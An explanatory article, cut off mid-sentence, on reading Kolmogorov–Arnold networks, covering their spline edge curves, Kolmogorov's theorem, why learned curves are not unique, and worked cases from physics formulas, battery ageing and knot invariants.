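# Reading Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: what their learned curves show, and when claims of physical meaning go too far

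## What a Kolmogorov–Arnold network is and what its curves show

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network in which every connection applies its own learned function of one variable. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs match known examples. In the most common kind, the multilayer perceptron, each connection multiplies its signal by one number, and each node adds its incoming signals and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In a KAN, the nonlinear functions are on the connections, training determines their shape, and the nodes only add. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced the design in its current form in *KAN* (2024) and named it after the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold.

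The plot of a function of one variable is a curve, so a small KAN fits on a page as a diagram of curves. This is much of its appeal to scientists. Physicists, engineers and medical researchers have trained KANs on their data, looked at the curves and judged them "physically plausible", meaning that they agree with what the field already expects. The value of such a judgement depends on what the curve does inside the network.

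### Edges, nodes and layers

Suppose one layer has $n$ nodes with values $u_1,\dots,u_n$. Node $j$ in the next layer adds up what arrives, which gives it the value

$$v_j = \phi_{j1}(u_1) + \phi_{j2}(u_2) + \dots + \phi_{jn}(u_n)$$

Here $\phi_{ji}$ is the edge function on the connection from node $i$ to node $j$ (many papers call it an activation function). Liu and colleagues build every edge function from the same two parts:

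$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s \sum_i c_i B_i(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The SiLU is a fixed smooth function, close to zero for large negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The sum on the right is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined at grid points. It adds together B-splines $B_i$, which are fixed bumps spaced along the grid, each multiplied by a coefficient $c_i$. A grid of $G$ intervals with polynomial pieces of degree $k$ (usually 3) has $G+k$ B-splines. Training adjusts $w_b$, $w_s$ and the $c_i$.

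Suppose an edge has a grid of four intervals from −1 to 1, and therefore seven cubic bumps, and its input is 0.5. Because 0.5 is a grid point, only three bumps are nonzero there, with values 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If their coefficients are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, the spline equals 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.75. The SiLU of 0.5 is 0.311, so with $w_b = 0.4$ and $w_s = 1$ the edge outputs 0.4 × 0.311 + 0.75 = 0.874. If a second edge sends −0.2 to the same node, the node's value is 0.674, which the next layer of edges takes as input.

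Each bump covers only a short stretch of the grid, so a training example changes only the few coefficients near its input value. Where there is little training data, the plotted curve comes mostly from the coefficients' starting values and the SiLU ramp.

The shape of a KAN lists the number of nodes in each layer. A KAN of shape [2, 5, 1] has two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, which makes 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 edge functions. Liu and colleagues trained one on 1,000 samples of $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$ and refined the grid in steps from 3 points to 1,000. The error on new data fell until the grid had about 50 intervals, then rose. Beyond that point, the extra detail in the curves came from the particular sample, so small wiggles on a fine grid may not reflect the true function.

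### Pruning, shading and what magnitude leaves out

Fifteen curves are already a lot to look at. Liu and colleagues thin them out by adding a penalty to the training objective, based on the average magnitude of each edge function over the $N$ training inputs:

$$|\phi|_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} |\phi(x^{(s)})|$$

The penalty combines the sum of these magnitudes with an entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is an edge's share of the total magnitude in its layer. A layer with ten edges of equal magnitude has an entropy of 2.3, while one with all its magnitude on a single edge has an entropy of zero, so training favours a few strong edges over many weak ones. After training, the software prunes the network, keeping a node only if its largest incoming edge and its largest outgoing edge both exceed a magnitude of 0.01. In the example above, pruning cut the [2, 5, 1] network down to [2, 1, 1],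 whose three curves are a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The diagram's simplicity comes partly from the penalty as well as from the data, and a stronger or weaker penalty may leave a different diagram.

Plots of KANs also shade each edge in proportion to $\tanh(3A)$, where $A$ is the edge's magnitude. An edge of magnitude 0.01 gets a shade of 0.03 and is almost invisible. The shade is 0.29 at magnitude 0.1, 0.91 at 0.5, and 1.00 at 2, so edges of magnitude 0.5 and 2 are hard to tell apart by eye, although the second is four times as large.

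An edge's darkness is an unreliable guide to its importance, though readers tend to treat it as one. An edge function that equals 5 everywhere has a large magnitude but no influence on how the output varies. Later layers may also amplify a faint signal or flatten a strong one. The follow-up paper *KAN 2.0* (2024) gives the example of a KAN trained on $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2 + (x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$. All four variables matter equally in this formula, yet the average magnitudes were higher for $x_3$ and $x_4$ than for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The paper proposes a different attribution score, which was equal for all four.

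### The theorem behind the name

In 1957 Kolmogorov proved a result that refuted a conjecture of David Hilbert's about functions of several variables. For any number of variables $n \geq 2$, every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube has the exact form

$$f = \Phi_1(s_1) + \Phi_2(s_2) + \dots + \Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}), \qquad s_q = \phi_{q,1}(x_1) + \dots + \phi_{q,n}(x_n)$$

with continuous functions of one variable throughout. For two variables that means ten inner functions $\phi_{q,p}$ and five outer functions $\Phi_q$, or in KAN terms a network of shape [2, 5, 1]. It sounds like a guarantee that curves suffice to describe anything.

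The theorem's one-variable functions do suffice to represent $f$, but nobody could read them. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, stresses that the inner functions are universal, a detail that loose statements of the theorem omit. The same $\phi_{q,p}$ serve for every $f$, and only the outer functions depend on $f$. A plot of the inner curves would therefore look the same whether $f$ described a battery or a tumour.

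*The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2021) gives a simplified version that shows how the construction works. Its inner function spreads out the digits of each input so that the sum interleaves them. For instance, inputs of 0.37 and 0.52 become the single number 0.3572. One outer function then works as a lookup table from that number to the output. The inner curve only encodes the inputs, and its ups and downs have nothing to do with how $x_1$ affects $f$. The inner function in this version is discontinuous, whereas Kolmogorov's are continuous but extremely rough. *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) plots a modern relative of them, the Köppen function, whose graph has a fractal-like structure.

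This roughness became a point of dispute soon after Robert Hecht-Nielsen proposed the theorem in 1987 as a foundation for neural networks. Girosi and Poggio replied with *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant* (1989). In a longer memo from the same year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (1989), they argue that a network that learns from examples must be smooth to generalize to new inputs and withstand noise, but the theorem's inner functions are highly non-smooth. Replacing them with smoother ones is not always possible, because Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1954 that some functions of several variables cannot be built from differentiable functions of one variable. Poggio and Girosi also object that the outer functions are at least as complex as $f$ itself and have no fixed form with tunable parameters, so the hard part of the learning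 problem remains.

Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, replied that both difficulties disappear if an approximation is enough, because ordinary smooth network functions can approximate Kolmogorov's staircase functions as closely as desired. This is a good answer for approximation theory, but it changes little for someone who wants to read the curves, because the smoothed functions still act as an address code.

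Liu and colleagues accept that the functions in the original theorem may be unlearnable, and they drop its prescribed shape [n, 2n+1, 1] to allow any width and depth. This relies on their claim that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have a sparse compositional structure, meaning that they can be built from a few simple steps that each involve few variables. Their example, $\exp(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2))$, has a smooth representation in a three-layer KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] but may have no smooth one in two layers. They also prove that if a function has a smooth representation of some shape, cubic splines on a grid of $G$ intervals can match it with an error that shrinks like $G^{-4}$, whatever the number of inputs.

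It is reasonable to expect functions from textbook physics to have smooth, sparse representations. But the proof assumes that such a representation exists, and Liu and colleagues knew of no version of Kolmogorov's theorem for deeper networks that would guarantee it. For a table of patient records, nobody can say beforehand whether one exists. Even if it does, training may settle on a different representation, because many sets of curves can compute the same function. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a trained KAN to be readable, and each network needs its own evidence.

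### One layer or several

Depth decides how much a single curve can tell a reader. A KAN with one layer and one output computes

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \phi_1(x_1) + \phi_2(x_2) + \dots + \phi_n(x_n)$$

Statisticians have used this form since the 1980s under the name generalized additive model (GAM). Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define it as a constant plus one "shape function" per feature, which may be a spline, a polynomial or a small neural network. If only $x_1$ changes, the output changes by exactly the change in $\phi_1$, whatever values the other features have, so the curve is the feature's whole contribution. Only the curve's vertical position is arbitrary, because adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged.

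In a deep KAN none of this holds for a first-layer curve. Take the product $x_1 x_2$, which a KAN of shape [2, 2, 1] can compute through the identity

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2$$

Both first-layer curves for $x_1$ are straight lines with slope 1, but the output rises with $x_1$ only when $x_2$ is positive. It falls when $x_2$ is negative and does not change when $x_2$ is zero. If $x_2$ averages zero and varies independently of $x_1$, then $x_1$ has no effect on average. The straight lines correctly describe one step in the calculation, but the output also depends on the squares in the second layer. Reading the lines as the effect of $x_1$ would therefore wrongly suggest a steady increase.

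The feature response, meaning the change in the whole model's output as one feature changes, therefore needs a separate computation. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, show how this works for a model made of units $g(\sum_p \phi_p(x_p))$, the smallest piece of a KAN with two layers. If $g$ is the identity, a unit is additive. If $g$ bends, it couples all the inputs. To get the average effect of feature $j$, they hold $\phi_j(x_j)$ at a value $t$ and average $g$ over everything the other inputs might add:

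$$H_j(t) = \mathbb{E}\; g\Big(t + \sum_{p \neq j} \phi_p(X_p)\Big)$$

Summing these over all units and subtracting the overall mean gives a curve that describes the whole model rather than one edge. On 35 benchmark regression tasks, these single-feature curves, together with surfaces for pairs of features, accounted for a median of 99.2% of the variance in the fitted model's predictions. So models with curved outer functions can often be reduced to readable plots, as long as the plots are computed from the whole model. However, the averaging treats features as independent, so when features are strongly correlated, it includes combinations that never occur.

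### A battery model that is an additive model

Ghosh and Roy (2026), in *Explainable Functional Relation Discovery for Battery State-of-Health Using Kolmogorov–Arnold Network*, use a KAN of shape [2, 1], the simplest case with more than one feature. As a lithium-ion cell ages, its internal resistance grows, so it gives off more heat while charging. The network takes the cell's temperature $T$ at one moment during charging and the charging cycle number $k$, and predicts the temperature a fixed time later as $A_1(T) + A_2(k)$. According to the heat equation, $A_1$ should be a straight line and $A_2$ should track the heat from resistance. State of health, which is the resistance of the new cell divided by its current resistance, then equals $A_2(0)/A_2(k)$. Across four cells, each with its own network, the average error in estimated state of health was 0.7 to 1.35 percentage points.

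Ghosh and Roy list GAMs among the methods they decided against, but their one-layer KAN is itself a GAM. They argue that a GAM has only splines as its basis, whereas a KAN adds a SiLU term, and that KANs scale better in grid size and depth. However, a spline plus a SiLU term is still a shape function under the definition of Zhang and colleagues, and depth is irrelevant in a network with one layer. Being a GAM is a strength of the model, because each of its two curves is one feature's contribution.

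The physical meaning of those curves is less certain. If $A_2$ rises from 0.20 to 0.28 over a cell's life, the final state of health is 0.20/0.28, or 71%. Adding 0.10 to $A_2$ and subtracting 0.10 from $A_1$ leaves every temperature prediction unchanged, but the state of health becomes 0.30/0.38, or 79%. Temperature data alone therefore cannot determine which value is right. The ratio is instead fixed by an extra term in the training objective, which penalizes any gap between $A_2(0)/A_2(k)$ and state-of-health values, for which the paper's baseline comes from voltage and current. Another term penalizes curvature in $A_1$, which would also produce the straight line that Ghosh and Roy count as a sign of physics-compliant learning. When they retrained without either term, the errors in state of health went up. The close match to state of health therefore comes only partly from temperature data,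 because the model was also trained to fit known health values.

### Four claims a curve may have to support

Researchers use plotted curves to back statements of very different strength:

1. The edge claim: this connection computes this function.
2. The response claim: the model's output changes in this way as the feature changes.
3. The association claim: in the data, the outcome varies in this way with the feature.
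4. The mechanism claim: in the world, the feature acts on the outcome in this way.

A plot is enough to check the edge claim. In a one-layer KAN, it is also enough to check the response claim, apart from the curve's arbitrary height. In a deep KAN, checking the response claim requires computing the response from the whole network.

The association claim is also about the data, so the model has to predict well on held-out examples in the range where the curve turns, and retraining from a new seed should reproduce the curve. When features are correlated, even good accuracy does not show that a feature affects the target directly. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the target depends directly on three features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, and in which $X_5$ is the square of $X_3$ plus a little noise. An additive model with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$ had a test error of 0.539, compared with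 0.528 for the model with the correct three features. Its curve for $X_3$ describes a real association but not a direct effect.

Zhang and colleagues object to papers that find a shape function and go on to postulate "that this is how it is in the real world". A network's internals alone cannot establish a physical mechanism. In the battery model, $A_2$ depends only on the cycle number, so it can reflect anything that warms the cell more in later cycles, whether resistance or a laboratory that grew warmer over the months of testing. The form of the curve does not identify a law either, because for one of the cells a cubic, an exponential and a trigonometric formula all fitted $A_2$ with an $R^2$ of 0.9998. Comparing a direct measurement of the cell's heat output with $A_2$ from a network trained without the health values would test the mechanism.

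## Formulas with known answers: one function, many sets of curves

When researchers train a KAN on a formula they already know, they can compare its curves with the right answer. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raise multiplication as a natural objection to Kolmogorov's theorem: if one-variable functions and addition are enough, how do they produce $xy$? Several combinations of them produce it, and the curve for $x$ looks different in each.

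### Four ways to multiply

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN of shape [2, 5, 1] on $f(x,y)=xy$, and pruning cut it to [2, 2, 1]. The remaining curves were straight lines and parabolas, in which they recognized the identity

$$2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)$$

One middle node adds $x$ and $y$, and the other adds their squares. For $x=3$ and $y=2$, the nodes hold 5 and 13, and the second layer computes (25 − 13)/2 = 6. *KAN 2.0* shows a KAN trained on the same function and explains it by the earlier identity with $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-y)^2$. The paper concedes that this is "far from obvious" from the diagram. It also gives two constructions that use logarithms.

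| Formula for $xy$ | Shape | First-layer curves for $x$ | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12(x+y)^2-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ | [2, 2, 1] | a line and a parabola | all values |
| $\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$ | [2, 2, 1] | two lines | all values |
| $\exp(\log x+\log y)$ | [2, 1, 1] | a logarithm | positive $x$ and $y$ |
| $\exp(\log(x+c)+\log(y+c))-c(x+y)-c^2$ | [2, 2, 1] | a logarithm and a line | $x$ and $y$ above $-c$ |

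With $y$ fixed at 2, raising $x$ by 1 raises the output by 2 in all four networks, so the feature response is the same. The parabola in the top row cancels against the $x^2$ term in the expansion of $(x+y)^2$, so it does not mean that $x$ has a quadratic effect.

For division of positive numbers, pruning left a KAN of shape [2, 1, 1] with two logarithmic curves and an exponential, which computes $x/y = \exp(\log x - \log y)$. A wider network can again avoid logarithms. Since $x/y$ is $x$ times $1/y$, the identity in the table's second row also applies, and the curves for $x$ become straight lines. For $x=8$ and $y=2$, the identity gives (8.5² − 7.5²)/4 = 4.

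The choice of network can affect which curves a reader sees for the same law. Liu and colleagues trained KANs on 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. For each equation, they list the smallest pruned shape with a test error below 0.01 and the pruned shape with the lowest test error. For division, these are [2, 1, 1] and [2, 2, 1, 1, 1]. The two shapes differ for 15 of the 27 equations, so choosing the simplest diagram instead of the most accurate model would often change the curves.

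### Stretching and flipping the curves

Even when the network's shape is fixed, its curves can change without changing the output. The [2, 1, 1] network for division can be written with base-2 logarithms, which keep the numbers in this example whole. For $x=8$ and $y=2$, the inner curves give 3 and −1, the middle node adds them to get 2, and the outer curve $2^s$ returns 4.

Doubling both inner curves gives 6 and −2, which sum to 4 at the node, and an outer curve of $2^{s/2}$ still returns 4. Negating the original inner curves instead gives −3 and 1, which sum to −2, and an outer curve of $2^{-s}$ also returns 4. The three networks agree for every positive $x$ and $y$, so we can't distinguish them by their predictions, however much data we have.

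In the flipped network the curve for $x$ falls from left to right, although a larger $x$ always makes $x/y$ larger. The chain rule shows why there is no contradiction. With $\psi$ for the inner curve of $x$, $g$ for the outer curve and $s$ for the value in the middle node,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = g'(s)\,\psi'(x)$$

At $x=8$ and $y=2$ the two slopes are about 2.77 and 0.18 in the original network, 1.39 and 0.36 in the doubled one, and −2.77 and −0.18 in the flipped one. Their product is 0.5 in all three. The sign and steepness of a first-layer slope therefore can't be interpreted without the slope of the outer curve.

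In all three networks, the curves for $x$ and $y$ slope in opposite directions because they feed the same node, where the same outer slope multiplies both. A reader can tell from them that $x$ and $y$ have opposite effects on the output, but needs the outer curve to tell which one raises it.

Standard KANs can make the flip exactly. The fixed part of an edge function satisfies $\mathrm{SiLU}(-x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(x)-x$, and a spline can supply the linear term across its grid. The magnitude penalty does not prevent the flip, since a curve and its mirror image have the same average magnitude. But the penalty favours flatter inner curves, because they can be shrunk without changing the outer curve's output values. The height of an inner curve therefore depends partly on how strongly the researcher penalized the network.

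### When the curves are unique

Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, a paper they have since revised, ask which curves are identifiable, meaning that no other perfect fit could have different ones. They study two-layer KANs of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} g_q\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} \psi_{qj}(x_j)\Big)$$

with $d$ features and $Q$ units. A unit is one middle node together with its inner curves $\psi_{qj}$ and its outer curve $g_q$. Anyone can raise an inner curve by a constant and shift the outer curve to compensate. Centering removes this freedom: every inner curve must average zero over its feature's range, and every outer curve must average zero over the data. Proposition 2 says that centering still does not make the curves unique.

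The scale of each unit's inner curves is still arbitrary. Multiplying the inner curves by any nonzero number $a$ and replacing $g(s)$ with $g(s/a)$ leaves the output unchanged. The curves also stay centered, because $a$ times an average of zero is zero. The doubled and flipped division networks are the cases $a=2$ and $a=-1$.

With only one feature, even the shape of the inner curve is arbitrary. For positive $x$, the function $x^4$ can be built from a parabola followed by another parabola, or from a straight line followed by a fourth power. In general, any strictly rising or falling function $h$ can reshape the inner curve as long as the outer curve first undoes $h$.

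With several units, the same function can also be split among them in different ways, which Liu, Chatzi and Lai call mixing. Suppose two units both have straight outer curves, and $x$ contributes $x^2$ in total. One unit could carry $x^2$ and the other nothing, or one could carry $x^2+5x$ and the other $-5x$. Someone who looked only at the line $-5x$ would conclude that $x$ lowers the output, but the $5x$ in the other unit's curve cancels it.

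*A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) proves that reordering the nodes in a hidden layer, along with their curves, leaves a KAN's function unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless, but Proposition 2 shows that even centered curves for the same function can differ by more than this reordering.

Proposition 3 gives conditions under which a single unit is almost unique. There must be at least two features whose inner curves are not flat. All curves must be continuous, and the outer curve must either always rise or always fall. If two units that meet these conditions compute the same function, then

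$$\tilde\psi_j = a\,\psi_j + b_j, \qquad \tilde g(s) = g\Big(\frac{s-\sum_j b_j}{a}\Big)$$

with the same $a$ for every feature. The curves can stretch, flip or shift, but they cannot bend.

The proof starts from the fact that each outer curve always rises or always falls. The output therefore determines the node value, so the node value in one unit must be a function $h$ of the node value in the other. If one feature raises the original node value by 0.1 while another lowers it by 0.1, the output doesn't change, so the other unit's node value can't change either. Equal steps in the original node value must then change $h$ by equal amounts, wherever they start, and a continuous function with this property is a straight line. Liu, Chatzi and Lai make this step rigorous with Pexider's equation, $h(u+v)=A_1(u)+A_2(v)$, whose continuous solutions are all straight lines. The argument fails with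 only one feature, because no second feature can offset its changes.

If the researcher also centers the curves and scales them so that the squared sizes of the inner curves add up to 1, only the sign remains undetermined.

### Which formulas pass the test

Division passes if $x$ and $y$ stay away from zero, where the logarithm has no finite value. Every KAN with a single middle node that fits $x/y$ exactly with a monotone outer curve has a logarithm as its curve for $x$. A reader can trust that this curve changes as much between 1 and 2 as between 4 and 8, but not the direction of the change. Multiplication of positive numbers passes in the same way when the network has a single middle node.

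Several other formulas from Liu and colleagues also apply one monotone function to one sum, and the curves trained on them had the expected shapes. One is $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, the earlier example of grid refinement. Another replaces the sine with a Bessel function, $J_0(20x)$, a wavy curve that formula-searching programs cannot identify unless it is in their library. A third is $\tanh(5(x_1^4+x_2^4+x_3^4-1))$, a stand-in for a phase transition, in which a system switches abruptly between two states.

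Proposition 3 covers two-layer networks, so it does not apply to the three-layer KAN for the distance formula $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$. Pruning cut this KAN from [4, 3, 3, 1] to [4, 2, 1, 1], which matches the steps a person would take: subtract, square, add, and take the root. The match is good evidence that training can find a sensible set of curves, but the function does not uniquely determine that set.

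The remaining toy task was to find the first decimal digit of a number between 0 and 1. The curves were spikes at the matching digits. A one-layer KAN can do this with one curve per digit and no outer curves, so stretching and flipping do not arise.

Proposition 3 only compares single-unit networks with each other, so passing the test guarantees nothing about wider networks that compute the same function. In the straight-line version of division, adding one middle node was enough to replace the logarithm.

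For several units, Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave the question open. They point out that a proof would have to rule out cases in which the values in different nodes are straight-line functions of one another. Multiplication shows how much can go wrong. Besides $(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2=4xy$, it is also true that

$$(x+3y)^2-(x-3y)^2 = 12xy$$

Two KANs of shape [2, 2, 1] can thus compute the same product, one with equally steep lines for $x$ and $y$ and the other with lines three times as steep for $y$. Requiring monotone outer curves would not rule out either network if $x$ lies between 4 and 5 and $y$ between 0 and 1, because every node value is then positive and squaring is monotone on positive numbers. So even the relative steepness of two features' curves may be arbitrary in a network with two units.

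### A fit that converges while its curves do not

More data does not solve the problem. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that the best-fitting KAN approaches the true function as the number of examples $n$ grows, if that function has a KAN form with smooth curves. Its average squared error shrinks at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2r/(2r+1)}$$

up to a constant, where $r$ measures the smoothness of the curves. The number of features does not appear in the exponent. In a simulation with five features and $r=2$, the squared error fell about 38-fold as $n$ rose from 400 to 25,600.

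The curves need not converge even when the predictions do. Suppose the best fit to 1,000 examples has inner curves close to $\psi$, the best fit to 2,000 has inner curves close to $-\psi$, and later fits keep alternating. The prediction error goes to zero, but the curves keep switching between two mirror images. Liu, Chatzi and Lai used this flip in their counterexample because their limits on the size of the curves rule out endless stretching but always allow a flip.

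Averaging curves over several training runs carries the same danger. A logarithm and its negative average to a flat line, so the feature would seem to have no effect. Aligning the curves' signs before averaging avoids this, at least in networks with one unit.

Parts of the outer curve can also be arbitrary for lack of data. The values in a middle node often leave some stretches of the outer grid almost empty, and the spline coefficients there can grow very large with little effect on the training error. Liu, Chatzi and Lai therefore cap them. In the simulation with five features, coefficients would have reached 376 without the cap, which was about 6. In a network with far too many grid points for 400 examples, removing the limits raised the error on new inputs by a median factor of 18. A large bend in an outer curve therefore deserves little trust until the reader has checked that there were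 data in that part of the grid.

### Relativistic velocities and the idea of rapidity

The most striking of the known formulas comes from special relativity. If one velocity $u$ adds to another velocity $v$ in the same direction, both as fractions of the speed of light, the result is

$$f(u,v) = \frac{u+v}{1+uv}$$

Liu and colleagues first built a KAN for this formula by hand. It used two layers to compute the product $uv$, one to invert $1+uv$, and two to multiply the result by $u+v$, for a total of five. They could not use logarithms to shorten it because velocities may be negative. The KANs they found by training and pruning had only two layers.

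Physicists know a reason why two layers can be enough. The rapidity of a velocity $u$ is $\operatorname{artanh} u$, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and rapidities simply add:

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$$

For $u=v=0.5$ the left side is 1/1.25 = 0.8. On the right, each rapidity is 0.549, their sum is 1.099, and the hyperbolic tangent of that sum is 0.8. The preprint has "arctan", the ordinary inverse tangent, instead of the inverse hyperbolic tangent. That would make the right side $\tanh(0.927)$, or about 0.73, so the printed identity is wrong, and Liu and colleagues must have meant the one above.

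They suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could have discovered it from the KAN. Proposition 3 gives this some support. If the velocities stay below a limit such as 0.99, the rapidity formula is a single unit with a monotone outer curve, and any other such unit that fits exactly must also contain rapidity, up to stretching, flipping and shifting.

However, the pruned network had two middle nodes (shape [2, 2, 1]), while the rapidity formula needs only one ([2, 1, 1]). The proposition does not cover networks with two middle nodes, so we cannot conclude from depth alone that either node computed rapidity. Liu and colleagues made the connection in hindsight, from a formula they already knew. They acknowledge that very compact networks can be harder to interpret, because they squeeze information into a smaller space than people find comfortable. A direct test would be to train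 a [2, 1, 1] network and compare its inner curves with the inverse hyperbolic tangent after rescaling.

The best pruned KAN was also less accurate than an ordinary multilayer perceptron, with a test error of 0.0012 compared with 0.0006. But it produced a diagram that could prompt a physicist to think of rapidity.

### Multiplication nodes

Products are common in scientific formulas, but they are hard to recognize in a diagram full of squares or logarithms. *KAN 2.0* (*Physical Review X*, 2025) therefore adds multiplication nodes. A layer of curves first computes sums as usual. Some nodes then pass their sum on unchanged, and others multiply two sums. When trained on $xy$, the network used a single multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines.

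This removes the need to encode a product in squares or logarithms, and a reader can see at once that the two features are multiplied. Many sets of curves still fit the data, though straight lines are the simplest choice. For $x=8$ and $y=2$, the node could multiply 8 by 2, 16 by 1, or −8 by −2, and the product is 16 each time. If both features are positive, it could also multiply their squares, 64 and 4, and the next layer could take the square root.

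*KAN 2.0* also describes a way to choose between rival networks, which it calls hypothesis testing. Its example is the relativistic mass of a moving object, $m = m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, where $m_0$ is its mass at rest, $v$ its speed and $c$ the speed of light. The researchers added two quantities that physicists often use, $\beta = v/c$ and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, as extra inputs. One training run produced the textbook product $m_0\gamma$, but a run from another seed used $\beta$ as well. They then removed $\beta$ and $\gamma$ one at a time and retrained. The test error was 0.00065 with $\beta$ alone and 0.000002 with $\gamma$ alone, so they preferred $\gamma$.

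Yet both networks can represent the right answer, because $\gamma$ is a function of $\beta$. With $\beta$ as the input, the network has to learn the curve $1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, while with $\gamma$ it needs only a straight line. The test favored the input that was easier for the spline to fit. That is a sensible reason to prefer a diagram, but it is no evidence that $\gamma$ is physically more fundamental than $\beta$. If two sets of curves fit equally well, retraining and comparing errors gives no basis for choosing between them.

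### Compiling known formulas into networks

A researcher can also start from the formula. *KAN 2.0* includes a compiler, kanpiler, that breaks a formula into a tree of operations and turns the tree into a KAN. The compiler adds edges that pass their input on unchanged where a branch is too short to reach the input layer. Kanpiler handled all 120 equations in the Feynman collection. The researcher can then widen or deepen the network, disturb its curves slightly and train it on data.

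Before training, a compiled network has no ambiguity of meaning, because the researcher knows which step each curve performs. During training the curves may drift, and the starting formula can also hold the network back. The authors of *KAN 2.0* show this with simulated data on a rubber-like material. The network had to predict one component of the stress from nine numbers $F_{ij}$ that describe the deformation. The true law was

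$$P_{12} = 0.42\sum_{k=1}^{3} F_{1k}F_{2k}$$

For small deformations this is close to $0.42\,(F_{12}+F_{21})$. When they compiled this approximate law into the network and trained it, they recovered the approximation with a few small corrections, and the loss fell only from about 0.01 to 0.007. A randomly initialized network recovered the true law with a loss of $6\times10^{-9}$. If they had tried only the compiled network, its familiar-looking curves might have seemed to confirm the approximation.

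In another of their examples, an assumption fills a gap that the data leave open. For a particle moving close to the speed of light, a KAN learned a curve for the kinetic energy, whose true form is $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}-1$ in suitable units. The software could not name this curve because its library holds only simple functions, so the authors fitted it with a second KAN of shape [1, 1, 1] and fixed the first step as a parabola. This is the one-feature case of Proposition 2, where any rising or falling function could have reshaped the inner curve. For the second step, the software ranked $x^{1/2}$ slightly above the correct $x^{-1/2}$. The authors could reject $x^{1/2}$ because they knew that kinetic energy must grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light.

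### Testing the function instead of the curves

Some of the tools in *KAN 2.0* avoid the ambiguity by examining the function as a whole. If $f$ is a sum of one part that depends on $x$ and another that depends on $y$, then its mixed second derivative is zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y} = 0$$

If $f$ is a product of two such parts, the same holds for $\log|f|$. These tests give the same result for every set of curves that computes $f$, and also work on networks without readable curves. On the earlier four-variable example, both a KAN and a multilayer perceptron ended training with the correct grouping, $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$.

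However, this method is sensitive to small errors. Adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its second derivative by as much as 100. The authors warn that the results can depend on the seed and on the threshold for treating a derivative as zero. The grouping can also change during training. For $\sin(x_1)/\sqrt{x_2^2+x_3^2}$, both kinds of network first appeared to be a product of three separate parts, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ were grouped together only after further training.

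## Knot invariants: which inputs matter and in what combination

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting, and an invariant is a quantity that no such deformation changes. The signature is an invariant, always an even whole number, that mathematicians compute from a surface bounded by the knot. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to predict it from 17 other invariants. Unlike in the textbook examples, nobody knows an exact formula, but mathematicians have proved an approximate one that the curves can be compared with.

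### From attribution to a theorem

Most knots are hyperbolic, meaning that the space around them has a natural geometry of constant negative curvature. Close to the knot, this space has a torus-shaped boundary that unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side is the longitudinal translation $\lambda$, a positive number that measures a trip along the knot. The other is the meridional translation $\mu = \mu_r + i\mu_i$, a complex number that measures a trip around it. $\mu_i$ is always positive, but $\mu_r$ can have either sign.

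Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, tested whether this geometry predicts the signature. The team, from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, trained a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 300 nodes. It was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% by chance, and was never off by more than 2. To find out which inputs it relied on, they computed an attribution score for each input $x_i$:

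$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error and $\mathcal X$ the set of knots, so the score is the average effect of a tiny change in the input. The inputs $\lambda$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ had the highest scores, and a new network with only these three inputs was just as accurate.

The scores gave no formula. Lackenby (2023), in *Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures*, recalls that the mathematicians first noticed a strong correlation between the signs of the signature and $\mu_r$. They then defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

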